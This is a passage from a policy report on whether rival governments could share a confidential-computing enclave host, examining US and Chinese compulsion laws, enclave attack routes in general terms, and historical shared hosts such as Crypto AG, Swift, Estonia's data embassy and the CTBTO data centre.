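Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a much bigger concern for foreign customers. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States for up to a year at a time. A special court reviewed the general procedures but did not approve individual targets.

The two officials could then direct a provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" and to protect the operation's secrecy. Under the U.S. Code, the government pays the provider for its help and protects it from lawsuits. A provider that objects can petition the court, which must dismiss a frivolous challenge within five days of assigning a judge and normally decides a serious one within 30. A provider that disobeys the court's order can be punished for contempt. Everyone files under seal,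 and the customer does not take part in the case.

In April 2024, Congress widened the list of companies that must help. The large cloud providers were already on it as remote computing services. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* now also includes any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Read literally, this could include the landlord of a data centre or a firm that repairs its servers. Such a firm might let someone reach a machine's memory without the cloud provider knowing.

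The Justice Department (2024) committed to applying the new definition only to the type of provider in a case that the government had lost before the surveillance court. Warner (2024) said in *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* that the Senate Intelligence Committee intended the same limit, and described the number of companies involved as extremely small. The government kept the type of provider secret, but the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, cites a New York Times report that it was a data centre for cloud computing. The group argues that Congress could have written a much narrower definition, which is a fair criticism because a later administration could abandon the department's commitment without changing the law.

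Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing directives remain enforceable until they expire, and providers keep their protection from lawsuits. Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that the current court orders run until 17 March 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress sat. Baratta (2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

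If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to seek a separate court order for each target under FISA's older Title I and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would add real protection for a private French bank but very little for a French or Chinese ministry, which meets the test automatically because it is part of a foreign government. Title I orders can also require named companies or people to give technical assistance in secret.

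### Making a provider attack its own enclave

Most of these powers are easiest to use when the provider can already read the data. If it can't, the government has to ask for something more unusual, and how unusual depends on what the customer has set up.

| The customer's arrangement | What the government could order | Nearest public precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores the data and the key | Decrypt the data and hand it over | Ordinary warrants for stored data |
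| The customer keeps the key but accepts any firmware the provider approves | Ship altered firmware and approve its measurement | The 2016 order to Apple, which the court withdrew |
| The customer keeps the key but relies on the provider's verifier | Sign a false verdict so that the customer's key service releases the key | None |
| The customer keeps the key, checks the chip's report and accepts only firmware it has reviewed | Let technicians open the server, or have the chip maker certify a fake machine | AT&T's room for the NSA, for access to a building; none for a fake machine |

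The Apple case is the closest public example of a government ordering a company to sign software that weakens its own product. In February 2016, a federal magistrate in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The order, which the Justice Department published, required Apple to disable the feature that could erase the phone after too many wrong passcodes, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay the software added between guesses. It suggested that Apple could do this with a signed software file that would run in that one phone's temporary memory.

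The legal basis was the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to exercise their other powers. Two weeks later, in a separate New York case, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request to make Apple bypass an iPhone's passcode, finding that the government had not shown that the Act allowed it. No higher court resolved the disagreement. The FBI got into the California phone without Apple and withdrew its case (Choi, 2017), and Pym (2016) cancelled the order the next day in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*.

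An order to Google for altered firmware could look much the same. Google would write a version that copies one customer's keys, sign it and load it onto one server. But the new firmware would have a new measurement, so Google would also have to list it as approved or make its verifier return a false result.

A false attestation raises a different legal problem. Apple's signature on a file authorises the phone to run it, so the signature isn't a false statement even if Apple signs under protest. But if Google signs a token stating that a genuine enclave is running an approved program when it isn't, Google is deceiving its customer. Glaze doubted that a non-authoritarian government could force a company to publish false statements, and an American company would have a serious free-speech argument against such an order. However, no court has ruled on a compelled false attestation in a public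 case, so Glaze's view is not settled law.

Section 702's wording might be broad enough to cover an order for altered firmware, since "assistance" has no obvious technical limit. A provider could object that a directive must also be lawful in other respects and disturb its service as little as possible. There is no public ruling on this question.

The cheap physical attacks on memory that appeared in 2025 may let the government avoid the argument over compelled signing. Its technicians could bring their own interposer, and the provider would only have to unlock the server room and say which machine to open. An order for access to a building is much less novel than an order to write malicious software. In 2003, AT&T gave the National Security Agency a room in its San Francisco building for equipment that copied internet traffic, as a former technician, Mark Klein, revealed in 2006. Because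 of these attacks, customers can rely less on the legal uncertainty about compelled signing to protect them.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such orders don't exist, because surveillance cases are secret. For example, in the litigation behind the 2024 change, a company fought the government over whether it had to help and won twice, and then Congress rewrote the definition. The public learned what sort of company it was only through a newspaper. The case is also evidence that providers sometimes resist, and that the surveillance court sometimes agrees with them.

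### Orders to Intel and AMD

A chip maker could help a government by using its root key to certify a fake processor or by signing an update that weakens real ones. Handing over the root key would be worse, because the government could then certify any number of fake processors without asking again.

The laws on stored data don't fit such an order well. Intel's root key is neither a customer's communication nor a record about a customer, so the CLOUD Act doesn't obviously reach it, and a national security letter certainly doesn't. A company that only sells processors isn't an obvious target for a section 702 directive. Intel is more exposed when it runs Intel Trust Authority, because a verifier offered to the public could count as a remote computing service. The government could also try the All Writs Act, or a Title I order, which isn't limited to communications companies.

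In 2013 a US federal court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to give the FBI the private key that protected all its users' connections, although the FBI wanted only one user's data. Lavabit's owner resisted until the court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, then gave up the key and closed the service. In *United States v. Lavabit* (2014), an appeals court upheld the penalty without deciding whether the demand for the key was lawful, because the owner had raised his main objections too late.

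No government is publicly known to have ordered Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to surrender an attestation key or certify a fake chip. Such an order would badly hurt the company if it became public, because all its customers rely on the same root. Intel has the lawyers to fight an order like this and would probably fight harder than Lavabit did.

To steal data using a fake certificate, someone also has to send the customer's data to the fake machine, which usually requires help from the host. The American government could send Google and Intel separate secret orders, and neither company would have to know about the other's. That wouldn't require a conspiracy between a cloud provider and a chip maker, which the Swiss cyber agency thought would be extremely hard to organise.

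### Chinese law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much more general. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

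Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security bodies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Those bodies must follow "strict" approval procedures. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, at most about $70,000. Alibaba could easily pay that, but it needs the government's goodwill to stay in business.

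China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give police and state security bodies technical support, and its Counter-Terrorism Law specifically mentions decryption. At least in a terrorism case, a Chinese official would have a clearer legal basis for ordering a Chinese cloud provider to open an enclave than an American official has under the All Writs Act.

People disagree about how far these duties go. In a 2018 declaration for Huawei, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law doesn't authorise the government to make manufacturers install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the written limits mean little when a company has no independent court to enforce them. Clarke's point seems more important for a foreign ministry. An American provider can also lose in a secret court, but the data centre company's victory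 shows that it can win. There is no comparable public case of a Chinese company defeating a demand from state security, nor any public case of the government ordering Hygon or Huawei to produce a false attestation.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law also prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If the FBI and a Chinese ministry compared lists of suspects on a server in Shanghai, the FBI might need the Chinese government's permission to receive the result.

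### Stopping the service

An enclave stops running when its host turns off the machine. The owner's secrets may stay safe, but the owner may lose the encrypted data if the only copy is on the host's disks.

The best-known recent dispute followed US sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended services to the court. Both statements can be true, because one official can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract. It remains unclear who switched the account off. Continued service to the institution may not help a clean room much if the sanctioned official has to approve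 each query.

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft services, including email, in July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara said that neither American nor Indian law required this and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A European decision had interrupted an American company's service to an Indian customer, so customers need to consider governments other than the provider's own.

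In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, without any government ordering it to. The Guardian and its partners had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated and found that the unit had broken its terms. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, so encrypting the data in an enclave might not have prevented the cutoff.

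These cases involve ordinary cloud services. No government is publicly known to have stopped an enclave clean room, but there is no technical reason to expect that stopping one would be harder.

### Two obstacles to a neutral host

Choosing a host that neither government can give orders to would avoid much of this, but each government can still stop its own participant from using that host. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list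 takes effect.

If a Chinese company had a restricted model tested in an enclave in Switzerland, the weights would leave China and run on a foreign server, which looks like deployment. The company could argue that the testers only exchange questions and answers with the model, as they would through an ordinary API, and never receive the weights. This is a reasonable argument unless someone can break the enclave with $1,000 of equipment. The commerce ministry would have to decide. If Beijing had agreed to the test itself, it could issue a licence, so the rule is a bigger obstacle for companies than for a facility set up by treaty.

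American export rules exempt some encrypted data, which suggests how such a dispute might go. Sending unclassified technology abroad doesn't count as an export if it stays encrypted end to end, nobody else gets the means to decrypt it, and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. But an enclave has to decrypt a model to run it. For the exemption to apply, a regulator would have to accept that decrypting the model inside a sealed processor doesn't disclose it to the processor's owner, and the evidence on physical attacks makes that hard to accept.

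The other obstacle is that governments may want cloud providers to act as inspectors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposes that providers secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. According to the paper, much of this is possible without reading customers' data. For example, a provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. If 10,000 H100 processors each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order on AI. The provider can work this out from the bill, even if every chip is running an enclave.

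However, the provider can't tell from a bill whether the customer is training a medical model or one that helps design weapons. To find out, the provider would need to see inside the enclave, or the customer would have to run a checking program that sends the regulator an attested summary. Rival states might accept a shared checking program if both had approved it, but they would be much less happy with a host that reported to only one of them.

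Such duties have made little progress in American law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not finalised the rule by the end of 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order on which the reporting requirement was based. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down their work. The governor vetoed it, and the narrower law that followed in 2025 applies to AI developers instead. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips through the cloud. The act would give providers a strong reason to find out who their customers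 are, though not necessarily what they compute.

### What would settle the question

For the United States, the most helpful development would be a published appeals court ruling on whether the government can make a company sign weakened software or issue an attestation it knows is false. Congress could also answer these questions when it debates section 702. The Congressional Research Service describes one bill that would renew the section unchanged and another that would add a warrant requirement and narrow the definition of a provider. Either bill could forbid orders for altered firmware, false attestations or root keys. Foreign customers would also learn something if Congress considered such a ban and rejected it.

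The government could also publish how many such orders it issues each year and have an independent inspector check the figure. A verified count of zero over several years would be far more convincing evidence that it doesn't issue these orders than the current lack of published figures.

Chip makers could make some orders easier to detect. If Intel published every processor certificate in a permanent log and required verifiers to reject any certificate missing from it, a fake processor's certificate would have to appear in the log to be accepted. Outsiders could then look for certificates that matched no chip Intel had sold, if Intel let them compare the log with its production records. Chip makers could also require staff in two countries with different legal systems to take part in each signing, so that neither government could compel a signature alone.

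A new statute would be less informative in China, because the doubt there is whether a company could enforce the statute's limits. A documented case in which Alibaba or Hygon refused a demand from state security, won in court and continued to do business normally would be much better evidence.

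## How neutral and shared hosts have fared between rivals

A ministry that doubts whether Google or Alibaba could refuse its home government might look for a host that answers to neither side. Governments and banks have tried this before. None of the six arrangements below was an enclave clean room, but each had parties that kept the machines, supplied the software, checked it and held the keys.

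### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. More than 100 countries bought them. Swissinfo reports that the company did business under the guise of Swiss neutrality. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. They bought the company in 1970, according to The Washington Post, which revealed the operation in February 2020 with German and Swiss broadcasters. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

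The agencies could read messages without having custody of the machines, which customers kept in their own embassies and set with their own keys. Crypto AG designed the encryption, and the agencies had it weaken many models. For example, a machine might use 100-bit keys but have a hidden flaw that means only 40 of those bits matter. An eavesdropper who can test a billion keys a second would need up to 40 trillion years to find the right one, but at most 18 minutes if they knew about the flaw. The ciphertext looks equally scrambled whether or not someone knows about the flaw, so a customer who tests the machine would probably notice nothing.

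A customer could also have confirmed that its machine really came from Crypto AG, but this would not have helped, because the genuine machine was weak. Likewise, attestation can confirm that a cloud provider's unpublished firmware is genuine, but not that it is secure.

Swiss neutrality did not protect the customers either. According to a translated summary, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a parliamentary committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about Crypto AG's secret ownership since 1993. The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages itself and did not tell the responsible minister. The ministers in office in 2020 had learned of the affair only in autumn 2019, as Swissinfo reported, and people in the defence ministry had destroyed files between 2011 and 2014. A neutral state can have its own reasons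 to keep quiet about a weakness in a product its companies sell.

The Post also reported that the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company of links to the West. The governments with the most to fear from the CIA therefore did not trust the supplier's neutrality. Many governments that did buy the machines probably lacked the experts to design or test their own encryption.

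### Swift

Swift is a Belgian cooperative of banks that carries payment instructions between them. Until 2010 it stored every message, including those between European banks, at centres in both the Netherlands and the US state of Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed.

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending Swift's American centre subpoenas for records related to terrorism. These were administrative subpoenas, which the Treasury issues itself. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* describes the centre as bound to comply. Swift told its board and the central banks that oversee it about the subpoenas, but not its members. It had warned members in the 1990s that it might receive subpoenas, but says that telling them about these would have broken its policy of not commenting on such matters. Most banks found out from American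 newspapers in June 2006.

That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that Swift had broken European privacy rules. The Belgian prime minister said Swift was caught between American and European law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. His government did not try to stop the transfers. According to Swift's published reply, the commission thought Swift should have alerted European authorities, who could then have negotiated a common solution with Washington. After a longer review, the commission concluded in December 2008 that Swift complied with Belgian law, as Swift (2008) announced.

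In response, Swift changed its system so that it no longer sent every message to every centre. It added a centre at Diessenhofen in Switzerland, and since early 2010 it has kept messages between European banks only at its European centres, so a subpoena to the Virginia centre no longer yields them.

But the American government did not lose all access to Europe's messages. An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since August 2010, lets the Treasury request data from Swift's centre in the EU. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request, and payments in the EU's standard euro scheme are exempt. The move replaced an order that Swift had to handle alone with a procedure that European officials supervise. That is a gain for a European bank, but the host can still read the messages, and governments can still get them. In 2013 Der Spiegel, citing documents from Edward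 Snowden, reported that the National Security Agency was also spying on Swift's traffic without going through the agreement.

Swift must also obey EU sanctions, which led it to disconnect Iranian banks in March 2012 and seven Russian banks in March 2022. Storing messages in Switzerland would not have helped those banks, because Swift is a Belgian cooperative.

Even so, American and Chinese banks both still use Swift. It is probably the best example of rivals sharing a host for confidential data, even though it has been public knowledge for 20 years that the host can read the messages and sometimes has to hand them over. One reason must be that few payments would be of much interest to a foreign state. Another is that a bank that left would find it hard to reach the others. Russia and China have also built their own payment messaging systems, which they can use for the payments they most want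 to hide.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia runs most of its public services online and has a hostile neighbour. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonian officials looked for a way to keep the state working if an attack destroyed the servers at home (Euronews, 2019). They chose a data embassy, a room of servers abroad with the legal protection of an embassy. An Estonian official told AFP, in *Estonia to open world's first virtual data embassy* (2017), that nobody would work there and that Luxembourg had offered a high-security state data centre and diplomatic privileges.

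The two prime ministers signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* in June 2017. Ordinary diplomatic law did not cover a room of servers, so they had to write the protections out:

- Luxembourg's police, judges and soldiers may not enter the room without Estonia's approval, and no court may order a search or seizure.
- Estonia owns the equipment, which is immune from every form of legal process. The data count as Estonian state archives.
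- Luxembourg must guard the room as well as it guards its own data.
- Estonia may use any encryption it likes.
- International and EU law govern the agreement, with Luxembourg's law filling the gaps. Three arbitrators settle disputes, and the one who presides may not come from either country.
- Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the equipment only to Estonia's representative.

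Estonia controls the software, the checking and the keys, while Luxembourg provides only the building. This divides control much better than a rented cloud does, and the ban on searches is stronger than any protection in a commercial contract.

The agreement still depends on Luxembourg's good behaviour. It lets Luxembourg's officials presume that Estonia consents to them entering in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action. With no Estonians on site, a false alarm could give a technician the 15 minutes that the TEE.fail attack takes. Keeping the keys in Tallinn would protect encrypted backups, but the servers in Luxembourg need the keys to run Estonia's services when Tallinn cannot.

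Nobody has reason to expect such an attack, because both countries belong to the EU and NATO, but for the same reason the case reveals little about rivals. Luxembourg gains nothing from Estonia's land register and would lose its reputation as a host by stealing it. Estonia also has the room to itself. An American agency and a Chinese ministry would each want to keep both the host and the other side out of the room, and the Estonian agreement has no rules for that.

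Some Gulf states want to offer similar protection as a business. Bahrain issued a decree in 2018 that applies the law of a foreign customer's own country to data it stores in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. The draft covers arrangements ranging from data embassies that foreign governments run under a treaty to commercial data centres where a foreign customer's law would apply. A decree is a weaker promise than a treaty because Bahrain can repeal its own law on its own, whereas Luxembourg has to give Estonia two years to move its data out.

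### The test ban data centre in Vienna

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its organisation, the CTBTO, monitors for them. More than 300 facilities around the world detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, sample the air for radioactive particles, and send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes a dedicated network that carries over 30 gigabytes a day between the stations, the centre and the member states.

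Under CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), each state owns and operates the stations for which it is responsible. The United States therefore relies partly on sensors that Russia runs, and Russia on sensors that the United States runs. To make this tolerable, the organisation uses digital signatures:

1. A tamper-resistant device at the station creates a private key that is meant never to leave it. The station signs each block of data with this key.

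2. The matching public key goes to a certificate authority that the CTBTO runs. The authority issues a certificate linking the key to that station.

3. The centre in Vienna checks every signature. It does not use data with a bad signature to look for explosions.

4. The centre passes on the raw data and its own analysis. Each member state can check the signatures again and do the analysis itself.

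The design relies on public-key signatures, which Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends for monitoring by many countries. If two parties shared one secret key instead, anyone able to check a message could also forge one. With a public key, Russia can check American data without being able to forge it.

A signature does not prove that no one has manipulated what the sensor measures, for example by shaking the ground beside it or putting a filter over an air intake. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes two further protections. The equipment sits in a locked vault with a switch that reports any intrusion, and analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, because an earthquake that appears at only one station is suspicious.

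The states also had to agree on who would issue the certificates. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how an international monitoring body solved this. The paper does not name the body, but its sensors and its members' worries about hidden weapons tests closely match the CTBTO's. The designers first considered splitting the signing key mathematically, so that several countries would have to combine their shares to use it. However, no practical method existed for the signature algorithm that many governments preferred because it could not also encrypt messages. The designers relied on procedure instead. Observers watched the station create its key and signed the certificate request, which several operators at the key centre had to approve.

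Crawford and Chadwick found that participants who understood the resulting system thought it worked but disliked the effort, while those who did not understand it tended to think the effort excessive. Crawford and Chadwick also concluded that the cryptography had not created the trust, which relied on the many countries, sensors and people already involved before the organisation introduced signatures. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, confirm that the organisation itself came to operate the certificate system. People still handle the keys by hand. In April 2026, operators nominated by member states could travel to Austria to learn how to create station keys and request certificates, according to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

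The treaty forbids the staff in Vienna to take instructions from any government, forbids governments to try to influence them, and gives them the immunities they need to do their work. A cloud provider's staff lack these protections, so a Google engineer in Virginia who received a secret order could not invoke them.

The arrangement has survived serious disputes, but they have damaged it. After an explosion during a Russian rocket test on 8 August 2019, four Russian air-sampling stations stopped transmitting. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reports that at least one was working again by 20 August. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) also describes analysts' suspicion that Russia had silenced the stations. Signatures can expose altered data but cannot force a state to transmit, although members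 did see at once that the data had stopped.

Rival states have kept the CTBTO's joint data centre going for more than two decades, but it has not made them agree about what the data mean. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the data from the CTBTO and other seismic networks inconclusive. The treaty would let inspectors visit the site, but it is not in force because the United States and eight other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. The data centre runs provisionally, and in August 2026 the EU was urging members to pay their overdue contributions (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

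The main difficulty in applying the Vienna example to a clean room is that the centre there keeps no secrets from its members. The treaty gives every state equal access to all stored data, so any member could notice the broken signature on an altered seismic record or catch a bad calculation by repeating it. An American agency that combined secret lists with a Chinese ministry could not check the result this way, because it would not be allowed to see the ministry's list. Signatures also don't reveal copying, so a thief could take every record without being detected by them. That would not matter in Vienna, where members can already see the data, but in a clean room it would expose the secrets the room was meant to protect.

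### American clouds in China

Chinese licensing rules have generally prevented foreign companies from running public clouds in China themselves. Microsoft therefore licenses its software to 21Vianet, a Chinese data centre company, which has run a separate copy of Azure since 2014. Amazon works with Sinnet in Beijing and with NWCD in the Ningxia region. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell Sinnet physical equipment for up to two billion yuan (about $300 million), while keeping its intellectual property. The arrangement resembles that of S3NS in France, in which a local company has custody of the machines and an American company writes the software.

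Chinese law applies to the operators, and Chinese regulators can inspect them. Customers can create and manage their own encryption keys, but if they use the cloud's key service, those keys are stored in hardware in China. AWS says that China's encryption regulator has certified the key hardware in AWS's Chinese regions.

Apple's case shows most clearly why the location of keys matters. In February 2018 it transferred the iCloud accounts of users in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the provincial government. Reuters reported that Apple would also store the keys to those accounts in China for the first time. Chinese authorities who wanted a user's files could then use Chinese law instead of having to go through American courts.

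In 2021 The New York Times reported that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers and that the keys were in the same data centres as the data. Apple replied that it controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security. Both accounts may be accurate, since Apple could control the software that uses the keys while someone else controls physical access to the computers. Recent physical attacks on enclaves suggest that physical access matters more.

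These arrangements have lasted mainly because they suit both sides commercially. The Chinese government gets custody, and the American companies can serve customers they otherwise could not. But foreign customers do not get a neutral host. An American agency would have no more reason to trust Azure in Shanghai than any other Chinese data centre, even though the software is Microsoft's.

### TikTok and Oracle

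The United States has made a similar demand of a Chinese company. American officials feared that China could order ByteDance, TikTok's parent, to hand over data about TikTok's American users or change what they saw. TikTok first responded with Project Texas, a plan in which it partnered with Oracle, an American software company. Under the plan, according to Fortune (2026), TikTok would store the data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code.

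American officials rejected the plan, which offered inspection in place of a change in ownership. The Justice Department told a court in 2024 that TikTok's source code had two billion lines, and that Oracle estimated it would need three years to review them. Programmers would keep changing the code in the meantime. Congress passed a law that year requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court left the law in place in January 2025, as ComplexDiscovery recounts.

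ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026 that gave a new American company control of American TikTok users' data, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The data stays in Oracle's cloud. The company will retrain the recommendation algorithm on that data and check the source code with Oracle's help, and outside experts will audit the company's security. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent of the company, which would be within France's SecNumCloud limit for a single foreign company. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX own 15 percent each.

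Oracle therefore stores the data, helps to inspect the code, owns part of the company and has an executive on its board. If Oracle's reviewers found an embarrassing flaw, publishing it could hurt Oracle's investment. The American government seems to consider this acceptable because Oracle is American. A Chinese participant in a clean room would want an inspector with fewer interests in the outcome.

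The deal did not remove ByteDance from the software either. According to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), it is unclear who owns the algorithm. Nikolas Behar, a cybersecurity expert at the University of San Diego, told PolitiFact that the code still comes from China even though it runs in Oracle's data centres. The new company depends on reviewers to find anything harmful in the code, as S3NS does with Google's updates.

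*TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026) reports that both governments approved the arrangement. But ByteDance hardly had a free choice, since the alternative was to lose a service with 200 million American users.

### Who did what

None of the six hosts used attestation in the sense of an enclave's signed report, so as the nearest equivalent, the table lists who checked that the system was behaving properly.

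| Host | Custody of the machines | Software | Checking | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Customers | Crypto AG, for the CIA and BND | Customers, who mostly missed the flaws | Customers, but the agencies could break the encryption |
| Swift | Swift | Swift | Auditors and the overseeing central banks | Swift, which can produce readable messages |
| Estonia's data embassy | Luxembourg guards the room, and Estonia owns the servers | Estonia | Estonia | Estonia |
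| Vienna data centre | Host states at the stations, CTBTO at the centre | CTBTO and its suppliers | CTBTO and every member state | Signing keys at the stations; members can read everything |
| American clouds in China | Chinese operators | Microsoft, Amazon and Apple | Operators and Chinese regulators | Customers or operators; Apple says it controls iCloud's |
| TikTok in the United States | Oracle | ByteDance and the new company | The new company, Oracle and outside auditors | Not public |

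Vienna is the only case where rivals can check the host for themselves and can all read the data. That openness replaces most of the trust that members would otherwise need to place in the staff. Estonia's data embassy comes closest to protecting a secret from its host, but one state owns everything there except the building.

Whether both sides chose the host also matters. China and the United States could dictate terms to Microsoft, Apple and ByteDance because each controlled access to a large market. Each government mainly wanted custody of data about its own people, and neither had to entrust its own secrets to the other. Two rival states setting up a clean room would both be exposed, and neither could use market access to force a particular host on the other. They would have to agree on one, as the members did in Vienna and as Estonia and Luxembourg did. That suggests the Chinese clouds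 and TikTok are poor models for a clean room between states, even though they are the largest and most recent of the six cases.

### Whether a neutral enclave service exists

No international organisation, neutral state or joint body is publicly known to run an enclave service that two rival states use for secrets. A private arrangement could exist, since intelligence agencies would not advertise one.

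None of the nearest examples fully tests a neutral host holding real secrets for rivals. Swift has tested enclaves with Google Cloud as a way for banks to train a shared fraud detector without showing one another their records. In September 2025 it reported on experiments with 13 banks that used artificial transactions. Swift is neutral by banking standards, but Google supplied the cloud. In 2022 the United Nations set up a laboratory where national statistical offices try out privacy technology. Its first members were the United States, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands, all of them allies, and they began with trade figures that were already public. The double-blind tests of a Gemini model ran on Google's own cloud.

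A neutral state could build an enclave service fairly quickly by combining Luxembourg's legal protections with processors that anyone can buy. Rivals would have to trust the host not to open the servers. The mutually verified data centre is meant to avoid relying on that trust, but nobody has built one.

### Why some hosts were acceptable

Rivals have accepted a host when they could check its work with their own equipment, as in Vienna, or when the data were worth less to them than taking part, as with Swift. Estonia accepted one because it kept the keys and owned the servers, and because its host was an ally with little to gain. A clean room for state secrets can copy some of these arrangements. Each side could keep its own keys, own some of the equipment, send observers to watch the machines create their keys, and insist on two years' notice before anyone closes the building. But the clean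 room cannot show both sides the data, and states would not need such an elaborate host for secrets of little value.

The most common failure was that users considered the host's nationality but paid too little attention to who could give it orders. Crypto AG was Swiss, but the CIA owned it. Swift was Belgian, but the copy of its data in Virginia was subject to American law. Hosts also kept the power to stop service, as when Russian stations stopped transmitting and Swift disconnected banks.

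Discovery took years whenever the host could copy data without changing them. Crypto AG's customers got confirmation of who owned the company only after 50 years, and Swift's members learned about the subpoenas only after almost five, in both cases from journalists. By contrast, the Russian stations' silence was obvious within days, because every member was expecting their data. Participants in a joint clean room would probably notice quickly if the host stopped working, but they might not learn for decades that it had been copying their secrets.
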